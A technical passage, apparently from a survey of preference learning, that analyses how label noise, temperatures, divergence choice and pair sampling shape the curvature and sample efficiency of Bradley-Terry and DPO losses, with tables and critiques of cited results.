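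Bong and Rinaldo (2022) had already observed, in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, that the Hessian of the Bradley-Terry likelihood does not depend on who won the comparisons. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend the underlying point to graded labels such as "slightly better". Cross-entropy is linear in the label apart from a constant, so only the average label on a pair enters the expected loss. For example, the loss curve is the same whether an average of 0.8 comes from hard labels that favour the first response 80% of the time or from a mix of 40% ties and 60% clear wins.

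The property depends on the form of the choice model. In a model that gives each possible label a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the loss for a recorded label is

log(sum of the exponentials of all scores) − (score of the recorded label)

The label enters the loss only through the last term, which has no curvature if the score is linear in the gap. The two Bradley-Terry scores are u/2 and −u/2, and a version that allows ties gives a tie a constant score, so none of these three labels affects the curvature. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add a label for responses that are incomparable because each wins on a different objective. Its score is a convex function of the gaps, so recording it subtracts curvature and can make the loss non-convex. They prove that with two or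 more objectives, no model with the limiting behaviour they require keeps the loss convex for every label. Wrongly recording "incomparable" would therefore change the curvature as well as the slope.

### A more curved minimum

At the minimum, σ(u) equals p̃, so the curvature there is p̃(1 − p̃). The table applies this to a pair on which every error-free label favours the first response (p* = 1).

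| Flip rate | Fitted gap at the minimum | Curvature at the minimum | Largest curvature anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Without flips, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, whose predicted preference probabilities can drift to 1, and adds a KL penalty that provably keeps the optimum finite. Flips also keep the optimum finite. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) makes this point for classifiers in general. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a prediction of exactly 1 has infinite expected loss, and the expected loss is lowest at a single probability below 1.

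For other values of p*, substituting p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p* gives

p̃(1 − p̃) = ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)² p*(1 − p*)

The first term, ε(1 − ε), is a lower bound on the curvature at the minimum, however one-sided the comparison. Flips never lower this curvature, because they move p̃ towards one half, where the product is largest. If labellers already split evenly on a pair, flips leave its curvature at the minimum unchanged.

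The floor matters most for clear-cut pairs. For example, a model might have one independent parameter for a pair whose true gap is 8 and another for a pair whose true gap is 0.5, both with a labeller temperature of 1. Without flips, the curvatures at the minimum are 0.000335 and 0.235, so the condition number there is about 700. With a flip rate of 10%, the curvatures at the minimum are 0.090 and 0.240, and the condition number is 2.7. This large reduction is the best case for the claim that noise helps optimisation, but it comes entirely from moving the minimum. At the old minimum, a fitted gap of 8, the noisy loss has exactly the same curvature as the clean one.

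The floor is also a property of the expected loss, which averages over all the labels a pair might receive. Bong and Rinaldo recall a condition, due to Zermelo and Ford, under which a finite sample of comparisons has a finite minimum. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. With two items, each must have won at least once. If labellers compare the same clear-cut pair ten times at a flip rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that all ten labels agree and the minimum is still at infinity. After fifty comparisons the chance is about 0.5%. With only one label there is nothing to disagree with it, and a flip sends the fitted gap to minus infinity. A preference dataset with one label per pair therefore has the floor only to the extent that pairs share features on which their labels conflict.

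### Noise that depends on the gap

Labeller temperature also produces contradictory labels, but it sets no positive lower bound on the curvature for clear-cut pairs. With temperature alone, the curvature at the minimum is σ(g/T)(1 − σ(g/T)), which falls roughly as exp(−g/T) for large true gaps g. The next table compares a labeller at T = 2 who never flips labels with a labeller at T = 1 who flips 10% of them.

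| True gap | T = 1, no flips | T = 2, no flips | T = 1, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| 16 | 0.0000001 | 0.00034 | 0.090 |

At a gap of 4, the two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart, since about 12% and 11% of labels favour the worse response. At a gap of 16, the hotter labeller chooses the worse response about three times in ten thousand, and the minimum is nearly as flat as a clean one at half the gap. Even rare flips raise the curvature more than the higher temperature does here. A labeller at T = 1 who flips 1% of labels gives a curvature of 0.0099, about thirty times that of the hotter labeller.

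This difference limits which results carry over from the theory of uniform flips. Im and Li extend their generalisation guarantee from uniform flips to noise concentrated near the decision boundary by applying the uniform argument with the highest flip rate. This works for an accuracy guarantee because pairs with fewer wrong labels than the bound allows do no harm. A lower bound on curvature instead needs a positive minimum flip rate, which this kind of noise does not have.

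So the effect on the minimum depends on why labels are wrong. If nearly all of a dataset's contradictory labels come from close calls, the loss could have very flat minima on the clear-cut pairs even with a disagreement rate of 30%.

### Other divergences

The logistic loss corresponds to the KL divergence from the noisy preference probability to the model's. Some methods reverse the order and minimise

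KL(q ‖ p̃) = q log(q/p̃) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p̃)), with q = σ(u)

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues for this reverse KL on the grounds that maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL, whereas DPO minimises forward KL. With unlimited model capacity, both lead to the same policy. With limited capacity, a model fitted with forward KL tends to spread probability over all the good responses and some bad ones between them, while reverse KL makes it concentrate on one group of good responses. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument for image generators.

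Let a = log(p̃/(1 − p̃)) be the log-odds of the recorded label. Differentiating the reverse KL with respect to u gives

slope = q(1 − q)(u − a)

curvature = q(1 − q)[1 + (2q − 1)(a − u)]

For this loss, the curvature depends on the label through a. If a is positive, the bracket exceeds 1 for every u between 0 and a, so a model that starts with no preference and moves towards the minimum passes through a region where the curvature can be well above 1/4. For large a, the peak curvature grows by about 0.096 for each unit of a. Label flips keep a below log((1 − ε)/ε) however large the true gap is, so they bound the peak curvature.

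For a pair with a true gap of 8, a flip rate of 10% reduces the largest curvature from 0.835 to 0.335, which makes the guaranteed step size about two and a half times as large. In this case, noise does smooth the loss in the strict sense. However, the curvature is still negative over part of the range where the model has the order wrong, and the slope is still close to zero when the model is confidently wrong. At u = −8 and p̃ = 0.9, the slope is about −0.003, compared with −0.90 for the logistic loss.

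The squared difference of probabilities, (σ(u) − p̃)², lies between these two cases. Its curvature is

2q(1 − q)[q(1 − q) + (q − p̃)(1 − 2q)]

which again contains the label, though p̃ can only range from 0 to 1, so it cannot make the curvature grow without limit as a can. The table gives the largest curvature of each divergence for a pair with p* = 1.

| Flip rate | KL (logistic loss) | Reverse KL | Squared difference |
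|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | no finite value | 0.154 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.335 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.130 |

Noise lowers the smoothness constant of the squared difference by at most a fifth, to 0.125 when the labels are completely random. Yang and colleagues prove a bound in which clean and flipped losses share one constant. Their bound agrees with the logistic column, but it does not extend to expected divergences in general.

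Near the minimum the differences largely disappear. Both KL divergences belong to a family called f-divergences, which for two outcomes have the form

D = p̃ f(q/p̃) + (1 − p̃) f((1 − q)/(1 − p̃))

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Forward KL uses f(t) = −log t and reverse KL uses f(t) = t log t. If f is twice differentiable, the second derivative of D with respect to q at q = p̃ is f″(1)/(p̃(1 − p̃)). Changing the variable from q to u multiplies this by the square of dq/du, which is p̃²(1 − p̃)² at that point. The slope of D is zero there, so no other term survives, and the curvature at the minimum is

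f″(1) · p̃(1 − p̃)

The constant f″(1) is 1 for the KL divergence in either direction and 2 for the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two. Every smooth f-divergence therefore has the same lower bound on its curvature at the minimum when labels are flipped, up to this constant. The squared difference is not an f-divergence, and its curvature at the minimum is 2p̃²(1 − p̃)², which is only 0.016 at p̃ = 0.9.

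All of this describes a divergence from p̃ itself, which a developer with one label per pair doesn't know. For the logistic loss this makes no difference, because averaging the loss over labels gives the loss at the average label. Reverse KL lacks that property. It is also infinite against a hard label, so *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* replaces each label by probabilities of 1 − s and s, with s a small positive number. *f-PO* (2024) does the same for f-divergences generally. If the recorded label favours the first response with probability p̃, the average slope of the reverse KL becomes

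q(1 − q)(u − (2p̃ − 1)A), with A = log((1 − s)/s)

The minimum now lies at (2p̃ − 1)A instead of at the log-odds of p̃. With s = 0.01, a flip rate of 10% moves the minimum of a clear-cut pair from 4.60 to 3.68, while the log-odds of p̃ are 2.20. The largest curvature of the average loss falls from 0.526 to 0.448, a weaker effect than the 0.335 in the table. The curvature at the minimum is 0.024 instead of 0.09.

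Even that does not help an optimiser that processes one pair at a time, because flipping a label only mirrors the loss on the pair, and the mirror image has the same peak of 0.526. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) makes the related objection that a simplified form of *f-PO* does not, in general, preserve the original optimum. Changing the divergence can therefore change what the model learns from noisy labels as well as the shape of the loss.

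### Curvature and information

Label noise that raises the curvature of the loss does not make the labels more informative, even though statisticians often use the curvature of a log-likelihood to measure how much information the data contain. The Fisher information of a label about some quantity is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood in that quantity, at its true value, and the variance of a good estimate from n labels is about 1/(n × information). Without flips, and with both temperatures at 1, the fitted gap estimates the true gap g, so the curvature at the minimum equals the information about g.

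The two numbers separate because flips change what the fitted gap estimates. The curvature p̃(1 − p̃) is the information about the log-odds of the recorded label. To find the information about the true gap, one has to ask how much p̃ moves when g moves:

information about g = (dp̃/dg)² / (p̃(1 − p̃)) = (1 − 2ε)² [p*(1 − p*)]² / (p̃(1 − p̃))

At a true gap of 4, a flip rate of 10% raises the curvature at the minimum from 0.018 to 0.101, while the information about the true gap falls from 0.018 to about 0.002. Noise therefore lets a developer estimate the fitted gap more precisely but the true gap much less precisely. Raising the true gap from 4 to 5 moves the fitted gap by only about 0.1, so a small error in the fitted gap produces a large error in the estimate of the true gap. To estimate the true gap with a standard error of 0.5, a developer who knows the flip rate needs about 230 clean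 labels or 2,000 noisy ones.

| True gap | Curvature at the minimum, clean → 10% flips | Information about the true gap, clean → 10% flips | Labels needed, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 → 0.240 | 0.235 → 0.147 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 0.018 → 0.101 | 0.018 → 0.0020 | 9 times |
| 8 | 0.00034 → 0.090 | 0.00034 → 0.0000008 | 420 times |

Label noise removes the most information from the pairs whose minima gain the most curvature. At a gap of 8, nearly every label that favours the worse response is a flip, so such a label gives almost no evidence about whether the gap is 8 or 10. Much of the lost information may not matter if the developer only wants to know which response is better, since that takes few labels on a clear-cut pair.

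Raising the labeller's temperature can also increase the curvature at the minimum while reducing the information about the true gap, though less drastically. For a pair that a labeller orders correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, doubling the temperature raises the curvature at the minimum from 0.09 to 0.19 and cuts the information from 0.09 to 0.05. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varied the temperature in a small simulated gridworld, using a method that corrects a faulty reward function from comparisons. Raising the temperature to 1.1 made no difference to the true reward of the resulting policy, but doubling it made the policy worse. This fits the fall in information better than the rise in curvature at the minimum, though one gridworld is weak evidence.

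More comparisons can make up for information lost to label noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* considers a setting where labellers compare every pair of m responses and a rule picks the response with the largest share of wins. At any fixed labeller temperature, the expected shortfall from the best of the m responses goes to zero as m grows. But with a limited budget of comparisons, noise raises the unavoidable shortfall, and the effect depends on the temperature relative to the spread of the true rewards.

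Better labels can also add information without changing the expected loss. In the example from Liu and colleagues, labels that average 0.8 give the same expected loss whether they are all hard or include 40% ties, and the curvature at the minimum is 0.16 in both cases. The slope that a single label contributes has a variance of 0.16 with hard labels and 0.06 with ties, so estimating the fitted gap equally precisely takes three eighths as many labels when ties are included. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer grades reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, provided the grades are correct on average. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

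## How temperature and reward gap set the curvature

The preceding calculations set the loss temperature τ to 1. When τ varies, the curvature of the logistic loss depends on both τ and the fitted reward gaps, and the labels affect it only through those gaps. Raising τ lowers the curvature of every pair in the same proportion, which a change of learning rate can often offset. Large fitted gaps lower the curvature of only some pairs, and no single learning rate can correct the resulting differences between pairs.

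### The loss temperature scales every curvature

The loss depends on the fitted gap ĝ only through u = ĝ/τ, so each derivative with respect to ĝ brings in a factor of 1/τ:

slope = (σ(u) − p̃)/τ

curvature = σ(u)(1 − σ(u))/τ²

The curvature peaks at u = 0, so the smoothness constant is 1/(4τ²), or β²/4 in DPO. At β = 0.1 the constant is 0.0025, a hundredth of its value at β = 1.

These figures give the curvature with respect to the reward gap, but the optimiser updates the parameters. For a linear reward, ĝ = v·θ, where θ is the parameter vector and v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The largest eigenvalue of one pair's Hessian is then the curvature above times ‖v‖². A feature difference of length 10 multiplies the curvature by 100, which cancels the whole reduction from β = 0.1.

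*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a smoothness constant of 4/τ² for DPO with a softmax policy. If each response has its own logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability, the fitted gap rises at rate 1 with one response's logit and falls at rate 1 with the other's. So ‖v‖² = 2 and the constant is 1/(2τ²), which is an eighth of the paper's value but depends on τ in the same way.

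### When a change of temperature only rescales the parameters

If the reward is linear and training does not penalize or constrain θ, substituting θ = τφ gives u = v·θ/τ = v·φ, and τ disappears from the loss. The Hessian in θ is the Hessian in φ divided by τ², so every eigenvalue is divided by τ² and the condition number does not change. Doubling τ doubles the fitted reward but does not change any ranking or predicted probability.

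The same substitution applies to the path of training. A gradient step of size γ at temperature τ moves φ exactly as a step of size γ/τ² does at temperature 1. For a single pair with p̃ = 0.9, the minimum lies at u = 2.20. If the optimiser updates the gap directly, starting from zero, gradient descent with τ = 1 and γ = 4 comes within 1% of the minimum in 8 steps. At τ = 10 with the same γ, it takes about 1,100 steps. Raising γ to 400 brings the count back to 8.

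Su and colleagues conclude instead that a higher loss temperature speeds up DPO. Their theorem bounds the smallest squared gradient during training, and part of the bound shrinks as 1/τ². But the gradient contains a factor of 1/τ, so a small gradient here doesn't show that the minimum is near. When all labels favour the first response, the slope at u = 0 is −0.5 at τ = 1 and −0.05 at τ = 10, so its square is a hundred times smaller at the higher temperature before training begins.

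The rescaling argument has limits, and most real training runs cross at least one of them.

If a developer changes τ but keeps the learning rate fixed, the condition number stays the same but the number of steps changes, as the example shows. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, removes one of the two factors of τ from the number of steps. The other remains because the parameters still have to move τ times as far.

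A limit on the size of θ does not scale with τ. If the limit keeps every fitted reward gap below 4, the model can predict preference probabilities of up to 98% at τ = 1 but only 73% at τ = 4. The loss has more even curvature at τ = 4 because the model cannot fit the clear-cut pairs.

A penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² adds λ to every curvature, and this addition does not shrink as τ grows. If the preference loss alone has curvatures from 0.0025 to 0.25 at τ = 1, its condition number is 100, and adding the penalty with λ = 0.01 lowers it to 21. At τ = 10, the preference loss's curvatures are a hundred times smaller, and the condition number with the penalty is 1.2 because the penalty supplies most of the curvature. The fitted reward then mostly reflects the penalty.

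DPO uses a fixed reference model and starts training from it. For a log-linear policy, the substitution still works when applied to the difference between θ and the reference parameters, so the condition number again does not change. The resulting language model does change, because the gaps that grow with τ come from the policy's own probabilities. For a neural policy, there is generally no change of parameters that multiplies every fitted gap by τ, so the argument does not hold exactly, even for the curvature.

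### How the reward gap spreads the curvature

Multiplying out the sigmoid gives

σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)) = 1/(4 cosh²(u/2))

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). If fitted gaps range up to G in either direction, the largest curvature is 1/(4τ²) and the smallest is that divided by cosh²(G/2τ). The ratio between them is therefore cosh²(G/2τ), which is about 2.4 at G/τ = 2, 14 at G/τ = 4 and 746 at G/τ = 8. Beyond that it is close to e^(G/τ)/4, so each further unit of scaled gap multiplies it by about 2.7.

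For a linear reward this ratio turns into a bound on the condition number. Let Σ be the average of vvᵀ over the training pairs, the feature-difference covariance. (It is a covariance in the strict sense if the order of responses is random, since the average difference is then zero.) The Hessian H is the average of σ(u)(1 − σ(u))vvᵀ/τ². In any direction z, the weight on each pair lies between the two extremes just found, so

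zᵀΣz / (4τ² cosh²(G/2τ)) ≤ zᵀHz ≤ zᵀΣz / (4τ²)

The largest eigenvalue of H is thus at most that of Σ divided by 4τ², and the smallest is at least that of Σ divided by 4τ² cosh²(G/2τ). Dividing one by the other cancels 4τ²:

condition number of H ≤ cosh²(G/2τ) × condition number of Σ

The temperature appears only in the ratio G/τ. If the model is free to rescale its parameters, G grows in proportion to τ, so the ratio no longer depends on the temperature. The bound also requires Σ to have no zero eigenvalue, meaning that no combination of features is the same for both responses in every pair.

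How tight the bound is depends on which pairs have the large gaps. In the earlier example, the reward gives 4 points for correctness and 1 for a unit of conciseness, and half the pairs differ in each. The condition number of Σ is 1 and the bound is 14, while the Hessian's actual condition number at the minimum without flips is 11. If instead both features have weight 1 but the first differs by 4 units in its half of the pairs, the gaps are again 4 and 1, but the condition number of Σ is 16 and the bound is 226. The Hessian's condition number at the minimum is only 1.4, because the pairs with long feature differences also have the large gaps, which reduce the curvature in the direction that would otherwise be steepest.

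A constant learning rate cannot take full advantage of this because it has to be small enough to be stable at the start, where all gaps are zero and the curvature in the steep direction is 2. The curvature in the shallow direction ends at 0.098, so the ratio that limits a constant step is about 20, well below 226 but well above 1.4.

### Labeller temperature and loss temperature

The two temperatures are easy to confuse, but the developer can change only the loss temperature after the labels are collected. In the table, one temperature changes at a time for a pair with a true reward gap of 4 and no label flips.

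| Labeller temperature | Loss temperature | Labels for the better response | Fitted gap | Largest curvature | Curvature at the minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0044 | 14 |

Raising the labeller temperature T to 2 changes only the curvature at the minimum, so the ratio of the two curvatures changes. Raising the loss temperature τ to 2 stretches the fitted gap and divides both curvatures by four, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The fitted gap is τg/T for a true gap g, so raising both temperatures to 2 returns it to 4. The ratio is then 2.4, as it is with the hotter labeller alone, because the labels are the same.

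### Flips limit the spread

In a model that can fit every gap freely, the cap that flips put on the fitted gap also limits the spread of curvature. With the loss temperature restored, the curvature at the minimum is at least ε(1 − ε)/τ², so the ratio of the peak to it is at most

1/(4ε(1 − ε))

which is about 25 at a flip rate of 1% and 2.8 at 10%. The loss temperature cancels here as well. For a given pair the ratio is 1/(4p̃(1 − p̃)), which depends on the flip rate and on the true gap divided by the labeller temperature:

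| True gap ÷ labeller temperature | No flips | 1% flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 14 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 746 | 24 | 2.8 |
| No limit | infinite | 25 | 2.8 |

Label flips barely change the spread in curvature when the reward gaps are all small, but when some gaps are large, flipping even 1% of labels removes most of that spread.

When pairs share features, the cap on the fitted gap no longer applies to every pair. In the example with correctness and conciseness, a flip rate of 10% gives fitted weights of 2.05 for correctness and 0.78 for conciseness. If the data also contain a few pairs in which one response is correct and three units more concise, their fitted gap is about 4.4, twice the cap of 2.2 for a freely fitted pair. Their curvature is then 20 times smaller than the peak, compared with 2.8 times smaller for a pair at the cap.

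A developer can impose a similar cap on purpose. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use held-out comparisons to estimate how uncertain each preference is, then train against the worst case within that uncertainty. When the evidence supports one response in a pair, their loss adds a fixed penalty of ε′ for each unit of scaled gap in that response's favour. Label flips at a rate of ε′ add the same term to the loss for a clear-cut pair. If ε′ is below one half, the loss for that pair alone is lowest at a predicted preference of 1 − ε′.

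### The same exponential in sample-size bounds

The factor that spreads the curvature also appears in theorems about how many labels training needs, because labels on pairs in the flat part of the sigmoid carry little information about the reward gap.

The guarantee from Chowdhury and colleagues concerns a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. Let m be the smallest value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) that their limits on the policy allow. Their formula for it is 1/(2 + e^(G/τ) + e^(−G/τ)), which is 1/(4 cosh²(G/2τ)) again. The number of labels sufficient for a given performance is proportional to

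1/(m²β²(1 − 2ε)²)

They summarise the effect of β on the error as e^β/β, which is large when β is very small or very large, and conclude that β needs careful tuning. This expression applies when the range of the policy's logits stays fixed as β varies. If the true reward is fixed instead, halving β roughly doubles the log-ratios the policy needs, so G/τ and the exponential factor hardly change. The remaining factor of 1/β still grows, because the parameters to be estimated are larger. Much of the apparent penalty for a badly chosen β is therefore due to the norm limit described in the rescaling argument.

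Their formula also multiplies the covariance side by a different condition number from the one that governs gradient descent. This number is the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under the policy being judged, divided by the smallest eigenvalue under the reference model. It is large when the trained policy relies on features that rarely vary across the reference model's responses, and more labels are then needed however well the optimiser works.

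The number of labels needed to measure a single reward gap does grow exponentially with the gap, so the growth is not just an artifact of the proof, and flips make it faster. By the earlier formula for the information in a label, the number needed at a large gap grows as 1/m without flips and as 1/m² with them, where m is now the value at that gap. With both temperatures at 1, going from a gap of 4 to a gap of 8 multiplies the number of labels needed by 53 without flips and by about 2,500 with 10% flips. The square in the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues is therefore about right for noisy labels but too pessimistic for clean ones.

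Later work has changed where the exponential enters. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose χPO, which replaces the log-ratio in DPO by the ratio plus its logarithm and so penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily. If the true rewards lie between 0 and R and the scaled gaps of the candidate policies stay below V, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most of order

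V e^(2R)/√n

for n labels, times a factor for how well the reference model covers good responses. The fitted range V enters only linearly. An example shows why that is possible. If the true gap is 2 and the fitted gap is 20, the curvature at the fitted gap is about 0.000000002, which looks hopeless. Yet the model predicts a preference of nearly 100% where the labels give 88%, and a modest number of labels exposes the difference. Only flatness at the true gap hides an error.

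The sufficient number of labels still grows exponentially with the true range R, through a factor of e^(4R). With V fixed, doubling R from 2 to 4 multiplies that number by about 3,000. Huang and colleagues call this dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model", but they offer this as a remark, not a theorem. For the clean labels they assume, the number of labels needed to measure one reward gap grows far more slowly than e^(4R).

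The guarantee for *LatentCP-DPO* uses the same bound B for the true and fitted scaled gaps. Its constant contains 20/(σ(B)σ(−B))², so it grows as e^(2B) for large B. With the most favourable value of the other quantity it contains, the constant is about 83,000 at B = 2 and 178 million at B = 8, too large for the guarantee to be useful at any realistic sample size. Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which confirms how the error depends on the number of parameters and on the number of unlabelled comparisons used in the final training stage. The lower bound's dependence on B is in an unspecified constant, so it does not show whether the exponential growth is necessary. The *LatentCP-DPO* guarantee is exponential in the range of both the true and fitted gaps, whereas the χPO guarantee is exponential only in the true range.

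All three guarantees assume a given set of pairs, but a developer who can choose the pairs may need far fewer labels. Measuring a reward gap of 8 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 12,000 clean labels if labellers compare the two responses directly. If there is a third response whose reward is halfway between theirs, measuring the two gaps of 4 and adding them takes about 900 labels in total. With a known flip rate of 10%, the direct comparison takes about 5 million labels and the two smaller comparisons take about 8,100 in total.

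### Which responses to compare

The choice of pairs affects the shape of the loss even before any reward gap has grown. If each response has its own logit, the DPO loss is flat along the logit of any response that never appears in a comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes such regions as plateaus where training receives no signal. For responses that do appear, it shows that the first-order change in a response's log-ratio depends on how often the response appears and on the difference between its actual and predicted chances of winning.

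They then work out the curvature in a simple model of online DPO. After each round, the current policy generates new responses and becomes the reference. A prompt is a vector x, a response is a number, and the reward is higher the closer that number is to a target. The policy draws responses from a normal distribution with mean w·x and standard deviation s.

At the start of a round the policy equals the reference, so every scaled gap is zero and the sigmoid contributes its maximum curvature of 1/4. Sampling can affect the Hessian only through the feature differences. Two responses lying e₁ and e₂ standard deviations from the mean have v = (e₁ − e₂)x/s, and the Hessian for that prompt is

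(β²/4s²) × average of (e₁ − e₂)² × xxᵀ

For two ordinary draws, the average is 2. Best-of-K sampling replaces one of them with the highest-reward response out of K draws. Far from the target, with K = 8, that response is the one of the eight draws furthest in the target's direction, so the average rises to 3.4 and the curvature is 1.7 times as large. Kim and colleagues find that the curvature grows with the square of the distance to the target, but this requires K to be large enough for the best draw to reach the target. Close to the target, the best draws lie near the mean, and best-of-K sampling cuts the curvature to between a half and three quarters of its value for two ordinary draws.

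The gradient behaves similarly. Kim and colleagues' bound on it is proportional to the average distance between e₁ and e₂, which is 1.13 for two ordinary draws and about 1.5 for best-of-8 far from the target. Near the target, best-of-K gives at least 0.80. They count this as an improvement because they use 0.56 for ordinary sampling, but their general formula gives twice that, 1.13, at K = 1. With the corrected figure, best-of-K sampling weakens the bound near the target.

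Curvature also changes from round to round. In this model the policy's standard deviation s shrinks during training, so the factor β²/s² rises, by 2β each round. With β = 0.1 and an initial s of 1, it goes from 0.01 to 2.01 in ten rounds. A learning rate near the safe limit in the first round would be about 200 times too large after those ten rounds.

Multiplying the curvature by a factor common to all pairs does no more than changing the learning rate. Larger curvature therefore doesn't help optimisation in general, as Kim and colleagues suggest, and neither does a smaller smoothness constant, as Su and colleagues suggest. The benefit of best-of-K sampling far from the target is better described as statistical, because each label carries more information about w when the responses differ more.

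Su and colleagues advise preferring pairs on which both the true reward and the current policy show a large margin, because the sigmoid is flat there. If the two margins agree, the policy has mostly learned those pairs, so they yield small gradients and little progress. In their theorem, they also mistakenly restrict μ, the weight of such pairs relative to uniform sampling, to values between 0 and 1. This makes the pairs rarer and the bound larger, whereas their stated conclusion requires μ above 1.

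Kim and colleagues also tried improved sampling on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced each preferred response in a public dataset with whichever of several samples a reward model scored highest, then repeated this with samples from the newly trained policy. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against ordinary DPO after one round and 58.6% after two. The replacement raised both the quality of the preferred responses and their distance from the rejected ones, so better examples alone could explain the gain, without any effect from curvature.

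## From one pair to a neural reward model

When the reward is linear in the parameters, wrong labels change the loss's gradient but not its curvature at any given parameter values. In a neural reward model, the fitted gap is itself curved in the parameters, and the labels determine how that curvature contributes to the loss's curvature. A neural network may also be flexible enough to fit wrong labels individually, in which case the extra curvature that flipped labels create at the minimum disappears.

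### Where the label enters the Hessian

Let y be 1 if the recorded label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. The loss on one pair depends on the parameters θ only through the fitted gap ĝ(θ), so the chain rule gives

gradient = (σ(u) − y)/τ · ∇ĝ

Both σ(u) and ∇ĝ change with θ, so differentiating again produces two terms:

Hessian = σ(u)(1 − σ(u))/τ² · ∇ĝ∇ĝᵀ + (σ(u) − y)/τ · ∇²ĝ

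The outer-product term, σ(u)(1 − σ(u))/τ² · ∇ĝ∇ĝᵀ, is the curvature from the linear case with ∇ĝ in place of the feature difference, and it is positive semidefinite. The label appears only in the gap-curvature term, which multiplies the gap's Hessian, ∇²ĝ. Flipping a label therefore shifts the Hessian by ∇²ĝ/τ, and it shifts the gradient by ∇ĝ/τ. In the expected loss, p̃ replaces y, so flips at rate ε add ε(2p* − 1)∇²ĝ/τ to the Hessian.

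If the reward is linear, ∇²ĝ is zero and the label drops out of the Hessian. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same result for DPO with a log-linear policy. The policy's normalising sum depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses, and the gradient of the remaining gap is the difference of their features, which is constant. Yang and colleagues rely on this to prove that flipped labels leave the Hessian unchanged.

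A real language model is not log-linear in this sense, even if training changes only its output layer. The model generates a response token by token, and each token's log-probability contains a normalising sum that depends on the tokens before it. Once two responses diverge, these sums no longer cancel. In the output layer, the chosen response then adds positive curvature to the loss and the rejected response adds negative curvature. A flipped label swaps the two. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimated output-layer Hessians for models trained with DPO and two related methods. It found that these Hessians often had both positive and negative eigenvalues, whereas DPO with a log-linear policy cannot produce negative ones.

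*LSC-DPO* (2026) points out that both terms shrink as the model becomes more confident in a label. If u is the scaled gap in the label's direction, the outer-product term has weight σ(u)σ(−u) and the gap-curvature term has weight σ(−u), leaving aside τ. At u = 4, both weights are 0.018. But if the label is wrong and the model orders the pair correctly with the same confidence, then u = −4. The outer-product weight is still 0.018, while the gap-curvature weight is 0.982, about 55 times its value at u = 4.

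### A two-weight network

The gap-curvature term can make the loss non-convex even in a two-layer linear network with one unit per layer. Suppose the gap is the product of the two weights, ĝ = θ₁θ₂. Its gradient is then (θ₂, θ₁), and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 everywhere. Suppose also that τ = 1 and that every error-free label for the pair favours the first response.

When both weights are zero, the gap's gradient is zero, so the outer-product term vanishes. The expected loss then has curvatures of ½ − ε and −(½ − ε), so this point is a saddle even with perfect labels. Gradient descent escapes a saddle at a rate proportional to the size of the negative curvature. With 40% of labels flipped, that curvature is a fifth of its value with clean labels, and training takes about five times as long to escape.

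The expected loss is lowest wherever θ₁θ₂ equals the log-odds of the recorded label. These points form a curve. Since σ(u) = p̃ at each of them, the gap-curvature term averages to zero, and the only curvature left is

p̃(1 − p̃)(θ₁² + θ₂²)

This is smallest when the two weights are equal. The table compares that flattest minimum with the minimum of a linear model, in which the gap is a single weight.

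| Flip rate | Fitted gap | Curvature at the minimum, one weight | Curvature at the flattest minimum, two weights | Negative curvature at the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.09 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

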